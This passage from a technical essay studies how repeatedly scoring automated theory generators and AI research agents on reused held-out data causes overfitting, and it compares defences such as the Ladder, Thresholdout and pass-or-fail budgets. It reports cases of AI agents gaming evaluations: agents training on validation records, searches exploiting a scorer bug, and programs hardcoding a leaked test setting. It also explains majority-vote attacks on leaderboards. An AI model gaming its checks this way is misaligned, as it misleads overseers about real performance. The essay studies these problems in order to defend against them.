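Controlling the error rate for each hypothesis does not ensure that most validated hypotheses are true. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 60% power and a 10% error rate, the system validates 60 true hypotheses and 90 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest two remedies that they have not tested. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of hypotheses, which raises the e-value threshold here from 10 to 10,000. The e-BH procedure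 instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of validated hypotheses that are false. It accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values if each of those is at least 1,000/(kα), so 50 hypotheses with e-values of 200 could pass together. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) takes the second approach to search for behaviors of AI models, using an evaluator that proposes new tests based on earlier failures.

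## How a generator can overfit to repeated checks

Most of the record counts in the previous section assume that the generator wrote its theories before anyone scored them on the held-out records. Few working systems work this way. A developer tests a theory, uses the result to decide what to try next, and tests that on the same records because new ones are expensive. This is called adaptive reuse, because later theories depend on earlier results from the same records. The generator never reads the records, but the scores can still lead it to theories that fit them by chance.

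### Three routes back to the generator

Scores can influence later theories in three ways. People may keep the theories that pass and ask the generator to build on them. The software may add the scores to the generator's context, which is the text a language model reads before it answers. Or the developer may use the scores as training rewards, which changes the generator's weights.

These routes can convey different amounts of information about the held-out data. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out days, half wet and half dry. Recording all the outcomes takes about 1,000 bits, so no feedback can convey more than that. Keeping the best of 20 theories conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so 100 rounds convey at most 430 bits. An exact score conveys more. A theory that guesses at random gets about 500 days right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so its exact score conveys about 6 bits.

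| Route | Example | Most it can convey about the 1,000 days | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep what passes | Best of 20 theories | 4.3 bits | Return to the theories as they stood before the choice |
| Scores enter the context | 400 exact scores | All 1,000 bits | Clear the context |
| Scores train the weights | 100,000 exact scores | All 1,000 bits | Restore weights saved before the training |

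These are upper limits, and a real generator would extract much less. Training comes closest to the limit because it uses so many scores. A set of 100,000 scores contains up to 600,000 bits, so the generator could fail to use more than 99% of those bits and still fit every day. Training's effects are also the hardest to notice, because a developer can read a context to see which scores it contains but cannot easily tell what a set of weights has learned. The weights may also be reused in the next project.

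By the union bound, measuring a theory's score to within 0.02 takes 4,600 records before the generator has received any results, 8,400 after one choice among 20 theories, and about 351,000 after 400 pass-or-fail answers.

### Four hundred random guessers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how much someone can learn from scores alone. They studied machine-learning contests in which entrants submit predicted labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A version of their method, with 1,000 yes-or-no labels split evenly between the two answers, works like this:

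1. Create 400 guessers, each of which answers every question at random.
2. Score each guesser on the 1,000 labels.
3. If a guesser scores below 50%, reverse all its answers.
4. For each label, take a majority vote of the 400 guessers.

The vote scores about 69% on the reused labels but 50% on fresh labels, where the guessers' answers are still random.

Before any reversals, a guesser gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The average distance from 500 is 12.6. After step 3, every guesser has at least 500 right answers, so the average rises to 512.6. On any one label, an average of about 205 of the 400 guessers are then right. The number of right votes has a standard deviation of 10, and it is above 200 about 69% of the time.

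Nobody saw a label at any stage. The only information that came back was whether each guesser had scored above or below half, which is 400 bits at most. Each of those answers says almost nothing about a particular label, but the vote adds up 400 slight hints. With k guessers and n labels, the vote's expected score on the reused labels is

Φ(√(2k/πn)) ≈ 1/2 + √(k/n)/π

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution and the approximation holds when k is much smaller than n.

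Blum and Hardt discard the guessers that score below half instead of reversing their guesses. In this example, that would leave about 200 guessers to vote and give a score of about 64%. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 random labels. The final submission scored far above chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

A theory generator could do the same with 400 weather readings that have nothing to do with rain. Its theory would reverse some of the readings and then forecast whatever the majority indicates, with 69% confidence. This theory would beat a constant 50% forecast by about 76 nats on the 1,000 reused days but lose to it by about 81 nats on 1,000 fresh days.

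A prior fixed in advance would reject this theory. Specifying which of the 400 readings to reverse takes 400 bits, which lowers the theory's log prior by 277 nats, far more than the 76 it gains. Adding readings does not help, since each one gains the theory about 0.2 nats but lowers its log prior by 0.69. But a developer who accepts any theory with a good enough held-out score is ignoring the prior.

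### Why the union bound does not cover the vote

The union bound holds for the 400 guessers because they were fixed before anyone scored them. With 95% confidence, all their scores on the 1,000 labels are within 7 percentage points of their true accuracy. The vote's score is 19 points too high, which the bound does not rule out because the vote was not one of the 400 and its makeup depended on their scores.

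To cover the vote, the developer would have to list every theory that the scores could have produced. Each guesser may or may not be reversed, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible votes. The bound for a list of that length is 37 points, which is valid but too large to be useful.

The table compares the vote with the best single guesser, again on 1,000 labels. The true accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Guessers scored | Best single guesser | Majority vote |
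|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 69% |
| 1,600 | 55.3% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 99% |

Picking the best of k fixed guessers on n labels inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(log k / n), so even 10,000 guessers inflate it only slightly. The vote's inflation is at first proportional to √(k/n), so it needs far more labels. For a fixed list, being 95% confident that every score is within 2 points of its true value takes about 12,100 labels with 400 guessers and 15,000 with 4,000. Keeping the vote's expected inflation to 2 points takes about 101,000 labels with 400 guessers and over a million with 4,000.

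Blum and Hardt prove that a leaderboard reporting nearly exact scores can be wrong by an amount of order √(k/n). They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error of lower order than √(log k / n), even when the entries are fixed in advance.

An ordinary search can produce a weaker version of such a vote by accident. Evolutionary systems combine parts of two successful candidates into a new one. Reinforcement learning makes a generator more likely to repeat whatever its high-scoring theories had in common, including features that scored well by luck. In both cases, one theory can accumulate many small coincidences.

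### Benchmarks that people reused for years

Image-recognition researchers have reused the same test sets for years, apparently with little harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, by closely following the original procedures. Existing classifiers were less accurate on the new images, but overfitting to the old ones was probably not the main cause, because each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one.

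Suppose an early classifier scores 90% on the old images and 80% on the new, while a later one scores 95% and 87%. The later classifier's developers had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set. If its extra 5 points came from that adaptation, it should have gained less than 5 points on the new images, but it gained 7. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores were lower on the new images because those images were slightly harder. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper on the smaller benchmark, likewise found that tuning models on the test error had not led to overfitting.

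In contests on the site Kaggle, entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a private leaderboard based on other records decides the final ranking. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that in 2019 Roelofs and co-authors compared the two leaderboards in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier examined one contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public records than on the private ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would cause, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

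One exception was a contest to detect the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that this team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and that its public results had a sharp peak that did not appear in its private results. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies the contests with the widest average gaps between public and private scores. A gap may also arise because one set of records is harder than the other, so its size alone does not measure overfitting.

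One proposed reason overfitting was so mild, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. Two random guessers disagree on about 500 of 1,000 labels, and luck typically separates their scores by about 22 labels. If two equally good models disagree on only 50, luck typically separates them by about 7. A thousand similar models therefore offer far fewer chances for a lucky win than a thousand unrelated ones. Blum and Hardt noticed that the best entries in their contest failed on roughly the same records.

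Another explanation is that benchmarks with many classes are harder to overfit, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives evidence for this. When there are two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so ruling out one still leaves 999.

People also use test scores less aggressively than the majority vote does. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who asks only whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best learns very little. Of the 400 random guessers, only about seven on average would set a new record, and the analyst would get the same answer, "no improvement", for all the others.

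This evidence comes mostly from people, who submit slowly and choose methods they expect to work elsewhere. An automated search may submit faster and select methods regardless of whether they would work elsewhere.

### Research agents on MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests and awards them medals by comparing their results with the private leaderboards. Its designers avoided the public leaderboards because they had found that entries sometimes overfitted to them.

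In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) raised the medal rate on a smaller version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7% by changing how agents search for and revise solutions. But the agents often failed to submit their best solution. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) cite the 2025 finding that choosing the final solution by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gap is probably larger than the damage from overfitting, because the highest test score is partly due to luck on the test records.

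AIRA2 is an evolutionary system whose agents write and revise machine-learning programs for up to 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared two versions of it. In the first, which followed the usual practice, agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In the second, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden 10% of the labeled data, and the final choice was based on another 10% that the search never used. The table gives the average percentile on the contest leaderboards, with standard errors of about 4 points.

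| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Two more days of search brought no improvement with self-reported scores, but agents with fixed scoring kept improving, even though they had less data to train on.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the search had overfitted to the hidden 10% of records that guided it. They compared choosing the final program by its score on those records with choosing it by its score on the unused 10%. Overfitting should have made the first method noticeably worse, but the difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising with both. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the data, had caused the earlier decline.

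I think this result is less reassuring for a theory generator than it sounds. The noise included lucky splits and bugs in the evaluation code. One bug produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data. A search that selects a program with such a bug is exploiting an error in its scorer, much as a theory can exploit an error in a learned likelihood estimator. The new scorer solved the problem here because it was an exact calculation. A fixed neural estimator would repeat its errors as consistently as its correct answers.

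The agents also tested few candidates. Earlier single-processor agents tested roughly 1 to 20 a day on compute-heavy tasks. Eight workers at the top of that range would score fewer than 500 in 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

### Short strategies and deliberate cheating

Bertran and colleagues tested research agents on eight tasks, from predicting incomes to training a small language model. An agent based on Claude Opus proposed models for up to several hundred rounds and saw each model's validation score. A separate holdout set, whose scores the agent never saw, measured its real progress. The validation and holdout scores rose together on all eight tasks.

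The researchers suspected that the agents had learned little about the particular validation records, and they tested this in two ways. In one, another agent summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Without the summary, it did only as well as the original agent's first attempt. The summary therefore contained most of what the search had discovered, and 32 tokens can hold little information about chance patterns in thousands of validation records.

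The other test replaced the scores with a single bit showing whether the new model had beaten the previous best. These agents did as well as the others on the holdout sets, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, where they had at most 50 attempts, their validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 percentage points.

The same agents overfitted badly under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also made the validation sets smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agents had trained their models on the validation records. Fresh agents could not reproduce these gains from a 128-token summary. Used as a warning sign, failure to reproduce caught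 all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

These experiments give good evidence that an agent can search automatically without overfitting. But most of the datasets were public, and Claude may have been trained on parts of them. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully resolve this concern. Each validation set also had at least 5,000 records, and a developer testing theories of a rare disease or an unusual storm may have far fewer.

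Two other papers from 2026 report similar results on evolutionary search. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution over a Menu* (2026) reports that held-out scores rose from the initial agents to the leaders after 6 rounds, again by round 11, and again for the final winners, on two tasks at two price levels each. The paper checks for overfitting by looking for a held-out score that peaks and then falls, but overfitting can begin earlier. If the training score rises by 10 points and the held-out score by only 2, the search has already gained much less than the training score suggests.

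*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) had language models write programs that estimate uncertainty. The programs evolved with Claude generalized better than the others, even though they used many input features, which classical theory associates with overfitting. The paper conjectures that the language model's prior knowledge, combined with selection among distinct programs, kept the search away from meaningless combinations. It doesn't test this separately.

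### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The team counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that some members of the team had entered their own models.

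Researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck affected its score. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high on average. Choosing among 27 versions conveys less than 5 bits, so even the narrowest of the three routes can change a ranking when competitors have similar scores.

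Training had a much larger effect. Singh and colleagues trained models on instruction data and varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. When they raised that share from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. The experiment doesn't show what training on scores alone would have achieved, because the models trained on users' actual conversations, which contain far more information than scores do.

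### What a theory generator would resemble

The most important difference between these cases is how many theories are scored per held-out record. Researchers had reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. If the labels had been yes-or-no and someone had deliberately combined 500 guessers by vote, the false gain would have been about 3 points. A theory written as a short program may take only seconds to score. A generator that tests 100,000 theories on 1,000 records makes 10,000 times as many attempts per record as those 500 guessers, and a vote on that scale could fit every record.

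The risk of overfitting also depends on the form of the theories. A generator that proposes recognizable mechanisms, such as the effect of sea temperature on rain, uses strategies that it could state in a few dozen words, like those of Bertran's agents. A generator that combines hundreds of small terms and adjusts each one according to the latest score is much more like the majority vote. A strong penalty on description length pushes the generator towards the first kind of theory, as long as the penalty is part of the decision to accept a theory.

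The Scientist AI design of 2025 lacks one protection that image classifiers had, which is that they made many of the same mistakes. It deliberately samples competing explanations, and varied theories share fewer mistakes. Variety is still worth having, but the developer should not expect 10,000 different theories to be as safe to test as 10,000 versions of one image classifier. Many checks on theories also have yes-or-no outcomes, so they lack the protection that 1,000 image classes provide.

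A single generator can also move from one case to the other during a search. Early on, theories may differ by 10 percentage points in true accuracy, and 1,000 records are enough to rank them correctly most of the time. Once the search has found the large improvements, the remaining candidates may differ by half a point, while chance moves each score by about 1.6 points. The ranking then depends mostly on chance, and a search that keeps following it will overfit to the reused records.

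## Limiting what repeated checks reveal

A developer who can't get new records for every theory can slow overfitting by revealing less about the old ones in each check. Several methods have proofs of how long the held-out scores stay reliable. They all need an independent scorer for the held-out records. In the examples below, scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout, which compares a model's training score with its held-out score and usually returns the training score. Their proof also covers other candidate scores, so a developer can use the learned estimator's score instead. The developer chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each theory, the software then does the following:

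1. If no budget remains, refuse to answer.
2. Compare the gap between the candidate score and the held-out score with the threshold plus random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the candidate score and leave the budget unchanged.
4. If the gap is larger, return the held-out score plus new noise and reduce the budget by one.

The table follows six theories with a threshold of 0.04 and a budget of three.

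| Theory | Estimator's score | Held-out score | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 3 |
| B, exploiting | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 2 |
| C, sound | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 2 |
| D, exploiting | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 1 |
| E, exploiting | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0 |
| F, sound | 0.86 | 0.85 | none | refused | 0 |

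For theories A and C, the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. Theory F is the best of the six, but the budget ran out before anyone could check it.

Thresholdout suits an analyst whose candidate scores are usually about right. The number of theories it can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out records, but the number of failures it can tolerate grows only roughly with the square of the number of records. Rewarding a generator with the estimator's score pushes it toward theories whose estimated and held-out scores differ widely. A budget of ten failures lasts for about 200 theories if 5% of them exploit the estimator, but only about 11 if 90% do.

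Dwork and colleagues describe a one-sided version that draws on the budget only for overrated theories. A developer could also measure the estimator's average gap on separate records and subtract it from every candidate score, so that a constant error doesn't use up the budget. If the budget still runs out quickly, the estimator needs repair before the search continues.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes unrelated to its label. An algorithm chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. With ordinary reuse of the held-out set, the reported accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, though the accuracy it reported could be off by up to its threshold of 4 percentage points. When 20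 of the attributes did predict the label, the algorithm still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

The settings in this experiment were looser than the proof requires. With the constants from the proof, the number of held-out records needed is

n = 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

where B is the budget, m the number of theories, β the permitted risk of a wrong answer and τ the permitted error. For 400 theories, a budget of ten, a 5% risk and an error of 0.02, this comes to about 400 million records. Testing every theory on its own batch of fresh records would take only 4.8 million. With a budget of ten, Thresholdout's guarantee becomes cheaper than separate batches only beyond about 32,000 theories. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, but a developer who uses looser ones is relying on experiments and not on the theorem.

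### The Ladder

The Ladder, from Blum and Hardt, releases a new score only when a theory beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. In the attack with 400 random guessers and 1,000 labels, a majority vote scored 69% when the scorer released exact scores. If the scorer reports only new records, the attacker learns of about seven useful guessers, and their vote scores about 55%. With a margin of 2.2 points, the scorer typically reports only two or three scores, and a vote among so few guessers is no better than the best one alone.

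Rounding the scores is a much weaker defense. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, where n is the number of labels. For 1,000 labels, that is 3.2 percentage points. At the time, the contest site Kaggle rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001.

The 2.2-point margin comes from a version of the Ladder that calculates the margin from the scores. It takes the difference between two theories' scores on each record and requires the new theory to lead by one standard error. On 1,000 labels, that is 2.2 points for two random guessers but only 0.7 for two theories that disagree on just 50 labels. Blum and Hardt describe this test as mainly heuristic, because later entries depend on earlier answers. On submissions from the Kaggle contest they examined, its rankings were very close to the original ones, and the differences were not statistically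 significant.

With a fixed margin, the Ladder's error is provably at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3) for k entries and n records. To keep the best reported score within 0.02 of the truth for 400 theories, the formula requires about 5.3 million records, slightly more than separate batches would take. For 40,000 theories, the Ladder needs about 7.3 million records and separate batches about 714 million.

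Bertran and colleagues used a simpler version for the Claude research agents that received one bit per model. It has no margin, but it stops after 50 models or seven improvements. The answers up to the seventh improvement can form about 14 million sequences, and a union bound over these gives a confidence interval. With 5,000 validation records, the interval is ±2.4 points for the first model and ±4.7 for the seventh. A sharper formula for classification shrinks the intervals by up to half, which was enough to show that the best models really had improved on earlier ones.

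The Ladder suits a search for a single best theory, but a system that weighs several theories also needs scores for those not in the lead. A developer may also want separate results for the log score, calibration and several predictive checks, but reporting them weakens the protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that if users can weight the criteria however they like, the number of records needed grows with log k for any fixed number of criteria. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of records needed grows with √k, because many more theories can become the best under some weighting.

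They demonstrated the problem on four language-model benchmarks. Their attack generated thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a rule's overall score only if it beat all earlier scores. In the other, the attacker saw a rule's score on every task unless an earlier rule had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials in the overall-score condition and 95% in the task-score condition.

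This was a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. They propose a Frontier Ladder, which adds noise and updates only when a model is clearly better under some permitted weighting. A developer of theories can more simply fix one weighting of all the checks in advance, which restores the ordinary Ladder's guarantee.

### Noise and differential privacy

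Thresholdout's guarantee comes from differential privacy, a definition designed to protect people whose data appear in published statistics. A procedure is differentially private if changing any single record barely changes the probability of any answer:

P(answer | D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer | D′)

Here D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and ε measures the loss of privacy. With 1,000 held-out records, changing one moves an average score by at most 0.001. If the software adds Laplace noise with a scale of 0.01, ε is 0.1, so changing a record makes any answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

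A theory can fit chance features of particular records only if the answers depend noticeably on those records. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes two properties that make differential privacy useful here. First, further computation on private answers alone cannot weaken their privacy, so the guarantee still holds if a generator trains its weights on them. Second, the privacy losses from successive answers add up predictably, so ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1.

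Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) prove in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* that if a private procedure's answers are close to the sample averages, they are also close to the population averages. The table shows how many records are needed to answer k questions with an error of at most α, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Questions and answers | Records needed | Multiple of 1/α² for 10,000 questions |
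|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact answers | log k / α² | 9 |
| Adaptive, exact answers | k / α² | 10,000 |
| Adaptive, noisy answers | √k / α² | 100 |

Noise helps a great deal when there are many adaptive questions, but they still need more held-out data than questions fixed in advance.

If the software adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score, the majority vote of 400 random guessers scores about 56% instead of 69%. But the noise also throws off every honest theory's score by about 5 points, and an attacker can get back to 69% by using 4,400 guessers. Submitting the same theory repeatedly would average out the noise, so the software has to return a stored answer or count each repeat against the budget.

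### What no efficient method can guarantee

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient procedure can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions from n records. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which nearly matches what efficient private procedures can achieve. For 1,000 records, n² is a million questions, although the proofs don't specify the constant.

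Both proofs construct a questioner that recovers the hidden records from the answers. Hardt and Ullman's questioner identifies one record at a time, using about n² questions for each. The questions come from a fingerprinting code, a technique invented to trace pirated films and software to the buyers who leaked them. Once the questioner knows nearly all the records, it can ask a question on which those records are unrepresentative. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that recovers the whole sample with about n² questions in total.

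The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern encryption depends on them. The questioner uses encryption to hide how each question applies to records outside the sample.
- Each record has enough attributes that an efficient procedure can't list every possible record.
- The questioner knows the distribution that the records came from, though not which records are in the sample.

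If each record has about n² yes-or-no attributes, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for a procedure with unlimited computing power. With fewer attributes, slow procedures can accurately answer more than n² questions. Bassily and colleagues' procedures take time that grows with the number of possible records, about 10³⁰ for records with 100 yes-or-no attributes.

The results rule out a guarantee for every possible search, but they don't predict that an ordinary search will fail after n² checks. A theory generator isn't given the true distribution, which the search is meant to find, and there is no reason for it to encrypt its questions. The Ladder and Thresholdout avoid the limit by answering less. The Ladder estimates only the best score, and Thresholdout stops after a set number of failures.

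### Simpler rules

**Pass-or-fail answers.** Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of failures. With 400 theories and at most ten failures, the possible histories of answers lead to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ different theories. By the union bound, about 60,500 records are enough to keep all their held-out scores within 0.02 of the truth. Without the limit on failures, 400 answers require the 351,000 records calculated earlier.

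The test can be any yes-or-no question about the records, including a posterior predictive check, but it needs a very low error rate on fresh data because the guarantee multiplies that rate by the number of possible histories. The test doesn't give a corrected score for a theory that fails, so Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset to compute one.

Fixing the number of checks limits how many theories the answers can lead to. With twenty pass-or-fail checks, that number is about a million, so 21,900 records are enough. The developer can still generate thousands of theories between checks, as long as they use other data to choose which ones to submit.

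**Rotating reserves.** The developer replaces the held-out records after a set number of checks. If each reserve is used for 20 checks, twenty reserves need about 25,700 records apiece, or 514,000 in total, compared with 351,000 for a single reserve used for all 400 checks. But the developer can start with 25,700 and collect the rest during the search. Rotation helps only if the developer replaces the records soon enough. LiveBench regularly refreshes its questions, but when Allouah and Duchi attacked a single edition, 2,048 submissions were enough to produce a false winner in 76% of trials, even when the attacker saw only new highs in the overall score.

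A **sealed final set** gives the search no feedback. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) used one while language models improved programs for graphics chips. The search measured each program's speed under some settings, and the final program ran once under a sealed setting. Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster under the measured settings, 16 failed to achieve that gain under the sealed one. For two of the 16, the hardware had no room for a further gain.

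Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally disclosed the sealed setting. Four winning programs contained special code for that setting and passed, which is weak evidence of how they would do under other settings. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared. A developer who seals the weather records but announces that the test will count switches in the weather risks the same problem.

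**The generator should receive no gradient from the check.** A gradient shows how a small change in each input would change the score. Suppose a generator's theory gives a probability of rain for each of 1,000 held-out days, and the software returns the gradient of the log score with respect to each probability. The gradient is positive for every wet day and negative for every dry one, so a single check reveals all 1,000 outcomes. Blocking gradients prevents this, but the generator could still learn from the scores if they were used as rewards, so they must stay out of its training too.

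The table compares the methods for a search that submits 400 theories, except where it gives another number. The record counts are large enough to keep scores within 0.02 of the truth with 95% confidence, assuming independent records.

| Method | Information released | Records needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout, ten failures | Rough agreement, or a noisy score for each failure | 400 million by the proof | None until the budget runs out |
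| Ladder with a fixed margin | A rounded score for each clear improvement | 5.3 million | None |
| Pass or fail, ten failures | About 65 bits at most | 60,500 | None until the tenth failure |
| Pass or fail, no limit on failures | 400 bits at most | 351,000 | None |
| Only 20 pass-or-fail checks | 20 bits at most | 21,900 | None, but the search must choose what to submit |
| 20 rotating reserves | 20 bits at most from each | 514,000 in total, 25,700 at a time | Waits for new records |
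| Sealed final set, one theory | Nothing until the end | 4,600 | No result until the search is over |
| No gradients | Whatever the remaining answers reveal | Depends on those answers | None |

For most theory generators, the best combination seems to be a few pass-or-fail checks during the search and a sealed set for testing the finished theory. Together they need about 26,500 records, and the guarantee follows from a simple count of possible answers. Thresholdout and the Ladder become more attractive when the developer must check tens of thousands of theories during the search and has millions of records.

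### Hidden improvements and informal reuse

All of these methods can hide real progress. The half-point differences that remain late in a search are smaller than the 0.7-point margin for two theories that disagree on 50 of 1,000 records. Several half-point gains together would exceed the margin, but the generator may abandon each one after receiving a report of no improvement. With 2,000 records, the margin for theories this similar falls to half a point. Allouah and Duchi found that wider margins reduced false winners but could hide real improvements.

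Limiting feedback may do little harm in practice. Bertran's agents did as well with one bit of feedback per model as with full scores. But their tasks were familiar machine-learning ones, for which a language model can already produce many good strategies. A generator working on an unfamiliar subject may depend more on detailed feedback.

Informal reuse is harder to prevent. A team may restart its search with a new budget on the same records, or read another team's report before proposing theories. If five teams each receive 20 pass-or-fail answers and read one another's results, the total is 100 answers, and the number of records required rises from 21,900 to about 91,000. With the Ladder, the data needed grow in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). The same applies to several copies of a generator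 that share results.

Each set of records should therefore have a single budget, shared by every project and generator that uses it. Bertran and colleagues enforced their limits in software by keeping the validation records outside the agents' workspace and letting agents reach them only through a program that returned the permitted answer. A developer can add a permanent log of every question and retire the records when the shared budget runs out. The log should also record when people look up why a theory failed, because those details can reveal more than hundreds of pass-or-fail answers.
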